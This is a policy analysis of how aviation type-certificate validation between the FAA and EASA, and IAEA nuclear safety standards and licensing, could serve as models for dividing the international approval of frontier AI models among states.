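# Aircraft type-certificate validation and nuclear safety standards as models for shared approval of AI models

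## Who approves a dangerous technology, and what approval consists of

Approval of a dangerous technology is a public authority's decision on whether a product or installation may come into use, and on what conditions. Passenger aircraft and nuclear power stations are two long-established cases. Airlines buy aircraft from foreign manufacturers, and a reactor accident can spread radioactive material into neighbouring countries, so states have spent decades working out which parts of approval to share and which to keep to themselves. Frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, now raise the same problem.

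The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft designs for the EU. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency through which governments agree common aviation standards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes standards for nuclear safety. Neither ICAO nor the IAEA makes national approval decisions. ICAO describes the interpretation and implementation of its standards as "a sovereign regulatory responsibility of state authorities", and the IAEA (2022) places ultimate responsibility for nuclear safety within a state entirely on that state.

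### Five functions inside one word

"Approval" covers five jobs: writing the standard, examining the design, authorising use in a territory, monitoring use, and withdrawing permission. The closest official list is in the IAEA's *Regulatory framework*, which gives a nuclear regulator's functions as regulations and guides, authorisation, review and assessment, inspection, enforcement, and consultation with the public. One body can do all five jobs, but a country can also hand one to someone else without giving up the other four. Much of the room for compromise over AI comes from dividing the jobs this way.

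In the United States, aircraft must meet the FAA's airworthiness regulations. Under *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, in the online edition of US federal rules (eCFR), an applicant must normally meet the requirements in force on the day of application. For the category that includes airliners, the application is then valid for five years. When a design has a novel feature that the regulations don't adequately cover, the FAA writes "special conditions", extra requirements meant to provide the same level of safety as the ordinary rules. The rules and special conditions that a design must meet make up its certification basis. The FAA therefore writes part of the standard only once it has a particular design to examine. In a field where most designs are novel, the examiner would probably write much of the standard too.

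**Examining the design.** The manufacturer, as applicant, does most of the work. It must show that the design complies with every applicable requirement, explain to the FAA how it showed this, and sign a statement that it has complied. It also submits the drawings, specifications, test reports and calculations, and must allow any inspection or test the FAA needs. Most aircraft must also be flown to establish their reliability, for at least 300 hours if they have turbine engines of a type new to certificated aircraft and at least 150 hours otherwise. The FAA then decides whether the design meets the requirements, or has other features that make up for any shortfall, and whether anything about the aircraft makes it unsafe for its category. The second decision lets the FAA reject a design because of a danger that no rule anticipated. If both findings are favourable, the applicant is entitled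 to a type certificate, which is the authority's formal finding that an aircraft, engine or propeller design meets its safety rules.

Nuclear regulators similarly work from a safety case. Under the IAEA requirements, the applicant submits a demonstration of safety, which the regulator reviews before authorisation and again during the life of the facility. The depth of review is proportionate to the radiation risk.

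**Authorising use.** Before it can fly, each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate in addition to the type certificate for its design. The airworthiness certificate attests that the aircraft conforms to the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. Nuclear regulation does not separate the design from the individual plant as cleanly. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) defines a licence as a regulator's authorisation to an applicant to take responsibility for siting, designing, building, commissioning, operating or decommissioning an installation. A nuclear licence therefore belongs to a named holder and a particular plant, and the holder bears the prime responsibility for safety. The equivalent for AI would be a deployment authorisation, a national regulator's permission to offer or use a given model in its territory.

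**Monitoring use.** The holder of a US type certificate must report thirteen kinds of occurrence to the FAA, including engine failures, fires and structural defects, within 24 hours of determining that one has happened. The rule in the eCFR exempts products that a foreign manufacturer builds under a US certificate for imported designs, so the FAA needs another way to learn of problems with them. The *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, the working agreement between the FAA and EASA, has a chapter on malfunctions and unsafe conditions. An authority that relies on another's examination may also have to rely on it for some of the later monitoring. Nuclear regulators send inspectors on a schedule and in response to events, sometimes without notice.

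**Withdrawing permission.** An American type certificate has no standard expiry date. It lasts until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends it, revokes it or sets an end date. States that join the nuclear convention must likewise have the power to suspend, modify or revoke a licence. Regulators can also take milder measures, such as an airworthiness directive, which is a legally enforceable order to deal with an unsafe condition. Under the nuclear convention, a state that cannot bring an existing plant up to the required level should plan to shut it down as soon as practically possible. The timing may take account of the country's whole energy situation and the social and economic effects, so a regulator's power to withdraw permission is weaker once people depend on the technology.

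### Two ways of dividing the work

In aviation, one authority examines a design in full and others rely on its work by agreement. The first is the certificating authority, normally that of the country where the designer is based. The importing country's authority, called the validating authority, decides how far to rely on that examination before issuing its own approval. Its limited review is called validation. If it recognises the first authority's approval with no review and no new certificate, this is called acceptance. Between the United States and the EU, the FAA is the certificating authority for American designs and EASA for European ones. Under their current procedures, which the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* page lists as Revision 7 with an amendment effective June 10, 2025, each gives the other's certification the same validity as if it had made the finding under its own law.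 The two sets of rules can differ. The FAA may certify an imported design if the foreign authority attests that the product meets American requirements, or that it meets the foreign authority's own requirements plus whatever the FAA adds to reach equivalent safety. The arrangement depends on confidence in the other side's competence, so the two agencies must tell each other about significant changes in their legal duties, organisation, standards and use of delegates.

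In nuclear power, an international body writes safety standards, but each state does its own examination and licensing. The IAEA's standards, which consist of fundamentals, requirements and guides, bind the agency in its own operations, and states choose whether to apply them through national regulations. States that join the Convention on Nuclear Safety commit to basic principles rather than to those detailed standards, and each must have a regulator with the legal authority, staff and money it needs. The convention has no procedure for one state to rely on another's licence in place of its own. Members report to one another and meet at least every three years for peer review, in which experts from other countries examine a state's safety record but cannot compel changes. If two members disagree about what the convention means, their remedy is to consult at a meeting.

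Aviation and nuclear safety both have international standard-setters, but national or, in the EU's case, regional authorities make the formal decision to admit an aircraft or license a reactor. Under the ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), every state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. The main difference is that aviation authorities try to do the examination once and share the result, while nuclear regulators each repeat it.

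Under the EASA procedures, the agency approves aircraft designs for the whole EU, while member states' aviation authorities issue airworthiness certificates to individual aircraft. This is perhaps the closest working example for AI of a supranational body examining a design and national authorities admitting the product. However, the arrangement rests on EU law, and a new worldwide AI body would have no comparable legal basis at the start.

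### When the developer belongs to several states

Suppose several states set up a company or organisation (an "international developer") to build a frontier AI model together. Who examines the model, and may one country still refuse it?

In aviation, the certificating authority is by default that of the "State of Design", the state or territory with jurisdiction over the organisation responsible for the design. International companies fit this rule without much trouble. The FAA and EASA define a "multi-national consortium" as a group of companies from several countries that agree to form a single company, which can have a legal home. An organisation that governments create by treaty might not have a legal home in the same sense, since its founders could place it outside the ordinary jurisdiction of any member, and the rule would then not identify a certificating authority. ICAO has met a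 milder form of this problem. In a study of economic liberalisation, its secretariat reported that increasingly multinational operations had raised problems for an essentially national system of safety regulation, and that a conference had asked it to clarify which state or states were responsible for oversight.

The founders could agree on a single examiner, such as the host country's regulator, a joint team from the members, or a separate international body, or they could let each country examine the model for itself. Each choice raises a problem of independence. Under the IAEA convention, a state must keep its nuclear regulator effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. A government that funds an international AI developer and hopes to profit from it is a promoter in the same sense. If all the members fund the developer, all their regulators work for governments with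 a stake in a favourable result. A regulator in a non-member country would not have that conflict, but it would probably have the least access to the model.

Members could commit in advance to recognising the common examination, much as the FAA and EASA accept each other's approvals of minor design changes without review. Or each could remain free to refuse approval, as states are with reactors on their own soil. Under American rules, a domestic applicant whose design passes is "entitled" to a type certificate, whereas the FAA "may" issue one for an imported product. That wording legally allows refusal, but it does not settle how freely the FAA could refuse designs from a partner to which it has promised equal treatment.

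Refusing a technology protects a country only to the extent that the danger stays outside its borders. The siting article of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires a state planning a reactor to consult neighbours that the reactor is likely to affect and, on request, to give them enough information to assess the risk themselves. It does not require their consent. A country that refused an AI model would be in a similar position if people elsewhere could use the model to harm it. It might then care more about having a say in the original examination than about its right to refuse.

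The question matters in late 2026 because governments have started to intervene. In June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two AI models, an episode Lawfare analysed in October. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement from the President of Finland signed by more than twenty leaders and ministers, proposes exploring an international institution for standards and verification. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took the FAA as the model for regulating frontier AI in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

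Several kinds of evidence bear on how to divide the work. Legal texts show each party's powers and duties, but not whether officials use their powers well. Audits and peer reviews give outsiders a look at how a regulator actually performs, although a visit captures one period and the host may have prepared for it. Accidents and political disputes show whether regulators still rely on one another when doing so has serious downsides. These cases are few and over-represent failure, so they are better for finding weak points than for measuring how often the system works. Joint reviews, in which several regulators examine one design, can show whether authorities can share technical work and still decide separately. They are the nearest thing to a trial run for an international developer. Tests and withdrawals of AI models show what governments have managed to do so far, under rules that are still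 changing. Proposals are the weakest evidence of what would work, but they show which divisions of labour people with a stake in AI are prepared to defend.

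## How aviation agreements let one authority rely on another's certificate

Two kinds of treaty govern how countries share aircraft approvals. The Chicago Convention of 1944, which nearly every country has joined, commits states to common minimum standards and requires them to recognise certain certificates. Bilateral agreements, such as the one between the United States and the EU, set out how far an importing authority will rely on the exporting authority's examination of a design. Both are needed because an aircraft can have valid papers for landing in a country but lack the design approval an airline there would need to register it.

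### What the Chicago Convention requires

Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, ICAO's member states must recognise a certificate of airworthiness from the country where an aircraft is registered, if that country's requirements are at least as strict as the minimum standards set under the convention. A French-registered airliner can therefore land in New York without American inspectors certifying it first.

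This duty concerns the certificate for an individual aircraft, not the type certificate for its design. If an American airline buys the same model and registers it at home, the United States must issue the certificate of airworthiness, and the FAA needs its own grounds for believing that the design is safe. Article 33 doesn't oblige it to rely on EASA for this, so bilateral agreements set out when it can.

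In Article 37 the member states agree to make their rules as uniform as practicable, and ICAO adopts international standards for them to follow, including airworthiness standards. Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard if it finds compliance impracticable or wants a different rule, provided it notifies ICAO, which informs the other members. But under Articles 39 and 40, an aircraft that fell short of an international airworthiness standard when it was certified must carry a list of its shortfalls, and it may enter other countries only with their permission.

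Annex 8 to the convention contains the airworthiness standards, but ICAO does not certify aircraft itself. The annex gives continuing duties towards the aircraft to the State of Design, whose authority must deal with design safety problems that emerge in service. The FAA's *Annex 1 Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, the design-approval part of the bilateral agreement between the United States and the EU, assigns these duties to the FAA and EASA.

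### How EASA came to certify for the whole EU

Until 2003, European countries' own authorities approved designs, and the United States dealt with each authority separately. The current procedures between the FAA and EASA still reflect this. If another company designed a modification for an existing aircraft, the FAA recognises an approval from before September 28, 2003 only if it came from France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands or Sweden. French approvals count only for products designed in France, while German ones also count for American products and some Airbus aircraft.

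EASA took over design approval on that date. In law, it carries out the State of Design functions on behalf of the member states, which still hold those functions under the Chicago Convention. National authorities kept other jobs, including approving many manufacturing organisations.

Agreements with the rest of the world took longer to change. The United States and the European Community signed their agreement in June 2008, and it entered into force on May 1, 2011, according to Breaking Travel News' *EU and US conclude cooperation agreement on civil aviation safety*. For more than seven years after EASA began certifying designs, the United States recognized its work under older agreements with individual member states. The FAA's *Type Validation and Post-Type Validation Procedures* (2005) also included a separate step in which some European authorities outside the EU issued their own type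 certificates for American designs after EASA had issued one.

### Accepting findings without accepting standards

The FAA's *Agreement between the United States of America and the European Community*, a working copy of the treaty with its first amendment, requires each side to accept the other's findings of compliance and its approvals, on terms set out in the annexes. Neither has to accept the other's standards, so EASA checks a European aircraft for the American market against American requirements. Each government still decides how safe an aircraft must be, while the authorities share the work of checking whether a particular aircraft is that safe.

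Either side may still act alone to choose its own level of protection, change its rules or respond immediately to a danger. It must tell the other within 15 days if an urgent measure affects their cooperation.

Reliance also extends to people outside government. Both authorities let approved companies or individuals make some findings of compliance, and each must treat findings by the other's delegates as the other authority's own. Delegation systems created after the agreement took effect must go through confidence-building first. But reliance doesn't pass automatically to third countries. If the FAA agrees to rely on Brazil's authority, the EU doesn't have to do the same.

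### Three routes to approval

A manufacturer seeking reciprocal acceptance must apply first to its home authority, which is EASA for applicants in the EU and the FAA for applicants in the United States, so it can't pick whichever authority it expects to be more lenient. When the manufacturer requests validation, the home authority, acting as certificating authority, checks that the product is eligible. It also verifies the manufacturer's classification of the project as "basic" or "non-basic", which largely determines the validation route, and sends the papers to the validating authority.

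| Route | What it covers | What the validating authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Minor design changes, basic major changes that leave the certificate and its data sheet unaltered, repair data, most replacement parts | Nothing beforehand: it receives no application and issues no certificate |
| Streamlined validation | Basic changes that need a new or revised certificate, and most new piston engines and propellers | Checks that the papers are complete, then issues a certificate within 15 working days for a change or 20 for a new type |
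| Technical validation | New aircraft, new turbine engines, non-basic major changes | Examines a limited list of items, then issues a certificate |

In acceptance and streamlined validation, the certificating authority does all the technical work. Under acceptance, it approves a change against both authorities' certification bases. Under streamlined validation, it certifies in writing that the design meets the importing authority's requirements, and the importing authority issues a certificate based on that statement. The importing authority may review a "basic" classification only after issuing its approval, as part of an audit.

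The FAA's copy of the annex also limits how much work the validating authority may do. A streamlined validation may take at most 4 working hours for a design change and 8 for a type certificate. A technical validation may involve at most 25% of the actions needed for a full certification, and the annex sets matching limits on fees. Those limits apply only once a joint board confirms that both authorities have reduced their involvement to these levels; until then, the fee is 95% of the charge for a full certification. The main purpose is to save money and time, but an authority that suspects a problem might reasonably want to spend more than 8 hours on it.

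Much of this system dates from Revision 6 of the procedures, in September 2017. Aviation Today reported that Revision 6 expanded the class of approvals that the importing authority accepts without technical involvement, allowed streamlined validation for some type certificates, and introduced work plans to define the importing authority's involvement in other cases. The two authorities also set up a sampling system to check that both sides were following the agreement. Partial review was already established by then. Under the FAA's 2005 procedures, the importing authority picked out "validation items" and left some of them to its partner.

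Revision 7, which took effect in November 2023 after the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, made a small change that may matter in law. Under the general principles in EASA's text of Revision 6, each authority made findings for the other. The equivalent passage in Revision 7 refers to recommendations for findings, which suggests that the importing authority makes the formal finding. In other passages, one authority still finds compliance on the other's behalf, so the practical difference may be slight. The 2025 amendment to Revision 7 did not change the three routes. EASA's text of the amendment mostly simplifies the documents for exported parts, and it gives the EU an easier way to approve existing modifications on small used aircraft from the United States.

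### What makes a project non-basic

A new type certificate for an aircraft is always non-basic. One for a piston engine or propeller is basic unless it needs a new special condition, exemption, or finding that an alternative to the rules is equally safe.

A major change to an existing design makes a project non-basic if it meets any one of ten criteria. These include a new special condition or exemption, new technology, a novel use of existing technology, and a method of showing compliance that the two authorities haven't already agreed on. The criteria also cover changes that affect noise, emissions, or the data that EASA uses for crew training. The certificating authority may designate any other change as non-basic if it thinks the validating authority should review it. "New" technology means technology new to the validating authority as a whole, so the authority can't reopen a subject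 just because the engineers on a particular project haven't seen it before.

Another criterion is that the change affects a "safety emphasis item", a subject the validating authority has singled out for its own attention. Each authority publishes a list of these items for each class of product. It may list a subject because its own standard is new or markedly different and takes engineering judgement to apply, because the authorities interpret similar standards differently enough to affect safety, because data on risks justify it, or because it is already acting on a known safety problem.

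The authorities are supposed to revise the lists often and shorten them. Once experience has made the importer confident that its partner will apply a requirement correctly, the importer can move that requirement to a second list, whose items do not trigger technical validation.

### What the validating authority may ask for

In a technical validation, the importing authority first sets a certification basis from its own airworthiness rules as they stood when the manufacturer applied to the certificating authority. Airworthiness rules it introduced between that application and the request for validation therefore don't apply. It also identifies "significant standards differences", meaning rules of its own that would require changes to the design or manuals, further demonstrations of compliance, or limits on operation. It can adopt the certificating authority's special conditions or write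 others.

The importer then draws up a work plan listing what it will examine. It can attend briefings on the whole aircraft to complete this list, but its technical review must stay within the non-basic criteria that apply to the project. Managers approve the initial plan and any later expansion. If the plan goes beyond the criteria, the certificating authority is expected to challenge it.

The importing authority needs a specific justification to read a test report. Normally the issue must be new to that authority and call for judgement, or a similar design must have been involved in an accident or incident. The importing authority requests data through the certificating authority, which also attends technical meetings with the manufacturer unless the two authorities agree otherwise. The importing authority's pilots typically fly a new aircraft to become familiar with it and to catch late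 problems, but they may not use these flights to repeat the certificating authority's tests.

The importer has a larger role in checking noise and emissions than in checking structural safety. By default, the manufacturer must submit its test plans to the importer at least 90 days before testing, and the importer's staff or authorised representatives must witness the tests. The authorities can agree to delegate this work. Part of the reason for the larger role is legal, so trust in a partner's technical work isn't enough to remove the duplicate review. American law requires the FAA to assess whether a new aircraft could be made quieter, and the earlier bilateral agreements didn't cover environmental approvals. EASA also examines most crew-training data for American aircraft itself, because the FAA system has no equivalent approval.

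### Design changes after certification

Manufacturers keep changing an aircraft throughout its production, so authorities need a way to avoid validating every change. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. Minor changes go through acceptance, while the route for a major change depends on whether it is basic and whether it alters the certificate or data sheet.

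Some major changes also count as "significant", which generally means the changed product must meet more recent rules. The validating authority must accept its partner's decision on whether a change is significant, but it decides which of its own rules apply to significant changes.

This gives the certificating authority a lot of power. The importer must process an application according to that authority's classification even if it disagrees, and can only mark the case for later audit. If an important change is misclassified, the importer might not see it until after approval. The system saves the most effort in the cases where the importer is least likely to notice a mistake, which is one reason the treatment of derivative designs drew so much attention after the 737 MAX accidents.

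### When the authorities disagree

If the FAA and EASA disagree about what a rule means, the interpretation of the authority that issued the rule prevails. EASA can't overrule the FAA on the meaning of an American requirement, even when EASA is doing the examination.

Other disputes start with the two project managers and move up through their managers. If they can't settle the matter, it goes to the Certification Oversight Board, made up of managers from both authorities. The Bilateral Oversight Board, which the FAA and the European Commission chair jointly, is the next level up. Each side has one vote there, and all decisions require consensus. There is no outside arbitrator. An issue that also matters to Canada and Brazil can go to a four-authority group that tries to find a common solution.

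If consultations fail, either side may announce that it will stop accepting the disputed kind of finding or approval. The suspension takes effect after 30 days and leaves earlier certificates valid. Under the FAA's copy of the treaty, either party can also end the whole agreement on 60 days' notice, again without cancelling existing certificates. Both measures affect more than one aircraft, so in a disagreement over a single aircraft, it is more useful for an authority to withhold its own certificate until the manufacturer meets its requirements.

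When a safety problem emerges in aircraft already in service, the certificating authority normally issues an airworthiness directive, and its partner normally adopts similar measures. If the importing authority sees a danger that the certificating authority doesn't, it may issue its own directive, but it should first consult the certificating authority and consider any written objections. The country where an aircraft is registered makes the final decision on action for that aircraft.

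The FAA and EASA treat revoked certificates less symmetrically. If EASA revokes a European type certificate, the FAA investigates and decides for itself whether to revoke the American one. Under the procedures, however, EASA will revoke its corresponding approval if the FAA revokes an American type certificate. An importing authority's freedom to reach a different conclusion therefore depends on the wording of each agreement.

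### How the authorities maintain confidence

Before the agreement took effect, each authority had to show the other that its certification system worked. To maintain that confidence, each now checks samples of the other's approvals. Every year, the importing authority selects accepted changes from a list its partner supplies and reviews them at its own offices. It can also make a visit if something looks wrong. Revision 7 no longer has the exception that left minor changes off the list in Revision 6.

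The audits can lead to better training, new safety emphasis items or changes to the procedures. The importer may use an audit to question an existing certificate only if it finds an unsafe condition or a failure to meet environmental requirements. This gives manufacturers certainty, but a badly reasoned approval can survive if nobody shows that the aircraft is dangerous.

Each authority may also take part in the other's internal quality audits and see the relevant reports. If one doubts the other's technical competence, the two must consult and propose a plan to correct the deficiencies. If the plan is not carried out on time, the matter can go to the Certification Oversight Board, and the doubting authority may eventually suspend acceptance. ICAO and the FAA also conduct wider audits of national authorities, which provide separate evidence.

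To judge how well the system is working, the joint board also reviews annual figures on the number of projects, the time taken to approve them and, for non-basic projects, the validating authority's working hours. For new non-basic types, the figures also include test-flight hours and the number of new technical issues the validating authority raised. The figures can show whether validation is getting quicker, but a fall in the number of issues could mean either that the certificating authority did better work or that the validating authority looked less closely. The sample audits are a better test of quality, although the procedures set no minimum sample size.

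### A new European aircraft at the FAA

Suppose a French manufacturer designs an airliner that is conventional except for one flight-control function, which uses software in a way that neither EASA nor the FAA has certified before. The manufacturer wants approval from both agencies at about the same time, so it requests a concurrent validation.

The aircraft needs a new type certificate, so the project is non-basic from the start. EASA sends the FAA a description of the aircraft and its novel features, a proposed American certification basis, and an explanation of how the manufacturer will show compliance. The FAA has 10 working days to acknowledge the application and 30 to ask for anything missing.

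Existing rules don't adequately cover the new function, so EASA writes a special condition. The FAA can adopt it, work out a common version with EASA, or impose its own. If the FAA's terms are stricter, the manufacturer may have to alter the design for the American market. The manufacturer is better off learning this while EASA is still examining the aircraft. In a "sequential" validation, where the manufacturer applies to the foreign authority late, it might have to change a finished design or repeat tests.

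The FAA then lists what it wants to examine. For this aircraft, the work might be divided as follows.

| Part of the design | Who checks it for the American certificate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The novel flight-control function | The FAA examines the parts it can justify reviewing, and EASA does the rest | New technology and a new special condition |
| Conventional landing gear and fuel system | EASA | No non-basic criterion applies |
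| A feature covered by an American rule that is stricter but well understood | EASA | The FAA expects EASA to apply the rule correctly |
| A feature on the FAA's safety emphasis list | The FAA decides how closely to look | The FAA has reserved the subject |
| Handling in flight | EASA, with familiarisation flights by FAA pilots | The FAA needs to know the aircraft but doesn't repeat the tests |
| Noise | The FAA approves the plans and witnesses the tests, unless it delegates this to EASA | Environmental approval has its own procedure |

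Even for the novel function, the FAA doesn't automatically repeat EASA's examination. Its engineers first learn how the manufacturer intends to show that the function is safe and what the manufacturer assumes. If they doubt an assumption, such as how quickly pilots would respond to a failure, they can request the supporting analysis or test report with managers' approval. They can't use the new function as a reason to inspect an unrelated fuel valve.

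It is hard to know which parts of the design are unrelated to the function. If the function changes the loads on the wing in turbulence, for example, a wing that looks conventional may need a fresh review. FAA engineers have to spot such effects during the briefings, and they depend heavily on what EASA and the manufacturer tell them. Limited review works best when a novel feature has few effects elsewhere, or when everyone understands those effects.

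After completing its list, the FAA tells EASA in writing that it is ready for a statement of compliance. EASA then certifies that the aircraft meets the American certification basis, including the parts the FAA didn't examine, and the FAA issues its own type certificate. If a later European aircraft uses the same function in a similar context under an unchanged special condition, the FAA's work on that condition is only administrative. The first aircraft therefore gets most of the scrutiny, and an error that both authorities make on it could carry over to the next one.

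### Air taxis and the attempt to agree on rules early

In that example, the rules were settled for everything except one function. Regulators have many more rules to write for electric air taxis, which take off and land vertically. In June 2025, authorities from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published the National Aviation Authorities Network's *Roadmap for Advanced Air Mobility Aircraft Type Certification* (2025), backed by the network's *Declaration of Intent* (2025). According to the FAA (2025), countries usually validate traditional aircraft against internationally accepted standards, but their standards for air taxis had begun to diverge.

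The main split is between the FAA's criteria and EASA's requirements. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Groundbreaking roadmap for aircraft of the future released* (2025) confirms that Britain has adopted the EASA version, and Australia and Canada plan to draw on the FAA's. New Zealand will choose suitable standards case by case. Both versions build on similar rules for small aeroplanes, which specify the performance a design must achieve and leave more freedom over how to achieve it.

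The five authorities plan to use these performance-based rules while they narrow the remaining differences and agree on acceptable ways of showing compliance. Agreed compliance methods can help even where the rules still differ, because one test may satisfy two requirements. If a test method contains a manufacturer's trade secrets, however, the authorities have to agree on a way around the restriction on sharing it.

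The authorities also want to replace a series of separate validations with a "one-to-many" process. The certificating authority would share its technical information once with all the importing authorities, which would coordinate their questions. Each importing authority would still decide independently which requirements to apply and whether to accept the aircraft. The authorities can start this without amending their bilateral agreements. The roadmap calls its approach "streamlined validation", but it involves technical work on the differences between standards, so it is closer to technical validation under the US-EU procedures than to their paperwork-only route.

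Air taxis are only starting to reach the market, but the roadmap came after applications to certify some of them. It includes figures from a June 2023 government audit for five projects already under way at the FAA. Existing regulations supplied about 60% of the certification basis for four of the aircraft, but only about 26% for the fifth. The National Aviation Authorities Network describes roughly 60% of the requirements as already known, which is fair for most of the sample but obscures how much a single unusual design can depend on new rules. The Network also warns that the shares will change as the FAA's work proceeds.

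The five authorities plan to begin with piloted aircraft, then move to remotely piloted and finally autonomous ones, adding criteria at each stage. They expect validation to take less effort as they accept more of the same standards and test methods, but more effort with each stage if they fail to converge. Their published timeline is only indicative because the technology is new and each authority has its own priorities and limits on staff. EASA, whose requirements Britain uses, is not one of the five, although the FAA hopes to bring in more countries.

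## How nuclear law combines international standards with national licences

Aviation authorities are still working towards common rules for air taxis, so that each can reuse more of the others' examinations. Governments have had common written standards for nuclear power for decades, yet each country still examines and licenses its own reactors.

### Whom the standards bind

Article III.A.6 of the IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute of 1956, authorises the agency to "establish or adopt" safety standards that protect health and reduce danger to life and property. The agency must apply them to its own operations and to any operation that uses materials, equipment, services or information it has provided. Otherwise, it applies them only if the state concerned or the parties to an arrangement between states ask it to. A country that builds a reactor without the agency's help has no duty under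 the Statute to follow the standards.

The agency has something close to a licensing power over the projects it assists. Before approving such a project, its Board of Governors, made up of member states, must consider whether the planned health and safety standards are adequate. Under Article XII, the agency may examine a reactor's design and approve or reject it, but only on the grounds of whether it meets the applicable safety standards, serves no military purpose and allows effective inspection. It can require safety measures and send inspectors with access "at all times to all places and data". If the state doesn't correct a failure within a reasonable time, the agency can suspend its help and take back what it supplied.

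The Statute also sets out in detail how members would deposit nuclear material with the agency, which would store it and pass it on. In practice, most countries bought reactors and fuel directly from one another, so the agency's power to approve designs has covered few of the world's reactors. An international AI developer might have more leverage if its model were better than anything its members could get elsewhere, because it could then make safety measures a condition of access.

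The IAEA Statute is a less encouraging precedent for regulating the developer itself. When the agency runs its own operations, its inspectors check whether it is following its safety measures. An AI developer with the same arrangement would have no outside examiner.

### Safeguards are not safety standards

Calls for "an IAEA for AI" often confuse two of the agency's jobs. Its safeguards inspectors check that states aren't diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It also sets safety standards to prevent accidents and limit the harm they do.

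Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Inspectors compare a plant's records with the material they find there, but they don't assess whether the cooling system would survive an earthquake. A reactor can therefore pass every safeguards inspection and still be dangerous. Safeguards are needed even at very safe reactors, because these could still be a source of plutonium for a weapon.

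The agency's powers also differ between safeguards and safety. A safeguards agreement gives it a right to inspect, and under the Statute the Board must report non-compliance to the United Nations Security Council. In safety matters, outside its own projects, the agency inspects only by invitation and can't order repairs. Even a legal right to inspect doesn't guarantee that inspections continue. In June 2026 the director general told the Board that the agency had stopped all field verification in Iran that February (IAEA, 2026). In the same statement, the director general discussed nuclear safety separately, as a concern that applies to every facility.

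Some of the confusion between safety and safeguards comes from the IAEA Statute. Article XII is headed "Agency safeguards", but under it the same inspectors check the agency's own projects both for compliance with safety measures and for military use.

A safeguards body for AI would check whether anyone was breaking an agreed limit on training or using models, perhaps by tracking chips and data centres. A safety-standards body would set out how to test a model and what the tests must show before release. The two might need different staff and very different rights of access. The record of safeguards inspections is therefore weak evidence about whether countries could share the approval of AI models. Uranium is also easier to account for than a model, because someone can copy a model without removing the original.

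### Principles, requirements and guides

The safety standards have three tiers, as the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation explains in *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*. The top tier is a single publication of fundamental principles. The second tier contains requirements, which use the word "shall" and set out what must be in place to protect people and the environment. If a plant falls short of a requirement, those responsible must take measures to reach or restore the required level of safety. The third tier contains guides, which use "should" and recommend ways of meeting the requirements. A country can take an equivalent measure instead.

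The rule that regulation should be proportionate to risk appears in all three tiers. The principle is that regulation must be as strict as the size and controllability of the radiation risks warrant. The requirements apply this to the regulator's reviews and inspections. The draft of the IAEA's new licensing guide, *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2026), adds that the regulator should consider the maturity of the technology, the experience of the licence holder and the complexity of the installation. A regulator reviewing an unfamiliar reactor design can use this advice to decide what to examine more closely.

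In the IAEA's safety standards, "shall" marks a requirement rather than a recommendation, but a requirement binds a state only if the state writes it into its own law or agrees to follow it. The UK regulator, ONR, used the standards as a benchmark when reviewing its own safety assessment principles. In April 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a rule to bring its regulations on transporting radioactive material into line with the IAEA's (Supko, 2026, *North American Member News April 2026*).

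Transport is an exception to the usual pattern. The IAEA's transport regulations, first published in 1961, form the basis of international rules issued by ICAO for aircraft and by the International Maritime Organization for ships. A reactor stays in one place, but a package of radioactive material may cross several borders on one journey, so differing national rules are more of a nuisance for transport. AI models are more like the packages than the reactors, which gives governments a practical reason to want common standards.

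### How a standard gets written

IAEA staff first prepare an outline explaining why a new or revised standard is needed. Committees of national experts and then the Commission on Safety Standards review the outline before drafting starts. The committees review the draft, member states comment on it, and the committees review it again. The Commission then decides whether to endorse it. Principles and requirements, but not guides, also need the approval of the Board of Governors.

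The Commission consists of senior officials from national nuclear regulators, according to Russia's regulator, Rostechnadzor (2025). The people who approve a standard therefore often work for the bodies that will apply it. This probably makes adoption easier but may discourage standards that would embarrass an influential member.

Reaching agreement takes a long time. The Board asked the IAEA in 1995 to consider combining three existing sets of principles. It began drafting meetings in 2000, and the unified text appeared in 2006.

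Revision of the licensing guide has been quicker, but is still slow compared with AI development. The published version is the IAEA's *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (SSG-12, 2010). The IAEA (2022) proposed a revision (DS539) to reflect later requirements and the experience of countries starting nuclear programmes. According to GRS's *In Entwicklung befindliche Safety Standards* (2025), a German list of drafts, six committees took part in the review, covering nuclear safety, radiation, waste, transport, emergencies and security.

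By January 2026 the draft was ready for the Commission. The Spanish regulator, CSN (2026), reported that a guide on licensing was due for review and approval at the Commission's next meeting. The German list of valid standards from GRS still gives the 2010 edition, and CSN's report doesn't establish that the IAEA has published the new guide. SSG-12 therefore still appears to be the published guide, and DS539 will likely replace it.

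Rostechnadzor reported that in December 2025 the Commission supported proposals to replace two rounds of review with one and to cut the review period from 120 days to 60. These changes would help, but an international AI body that took even two years to revise a test method might finish after developers had replaced the models the test was designed for. Broad principles could still be useful after that delay, but detailed tests would need a faster procedure, probably with less opportunity for every government to comment.

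### What the Convention on Nuclear Safety adds

States are free to ignore the standards, so after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, governments negotiated a treaty with more general obligations. The treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, entered into force on October 24, 1996. Under the IAEA's text, this required 22 ratifications, including 17 from states that each had at least one reactor that had already run.

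The convention covers civil nuclear power plants on land, along with storage and waste facilities on the same site that are directly related to running the plant. It excludes research and military reactors. Any state may join, whether or not it belongs to the IAEA. A regional organisation with powers in the field may also join, but it gets no extra vote. According to the IAEA brochure *The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*, the convention had 98 parties as of December 2025, including the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom).

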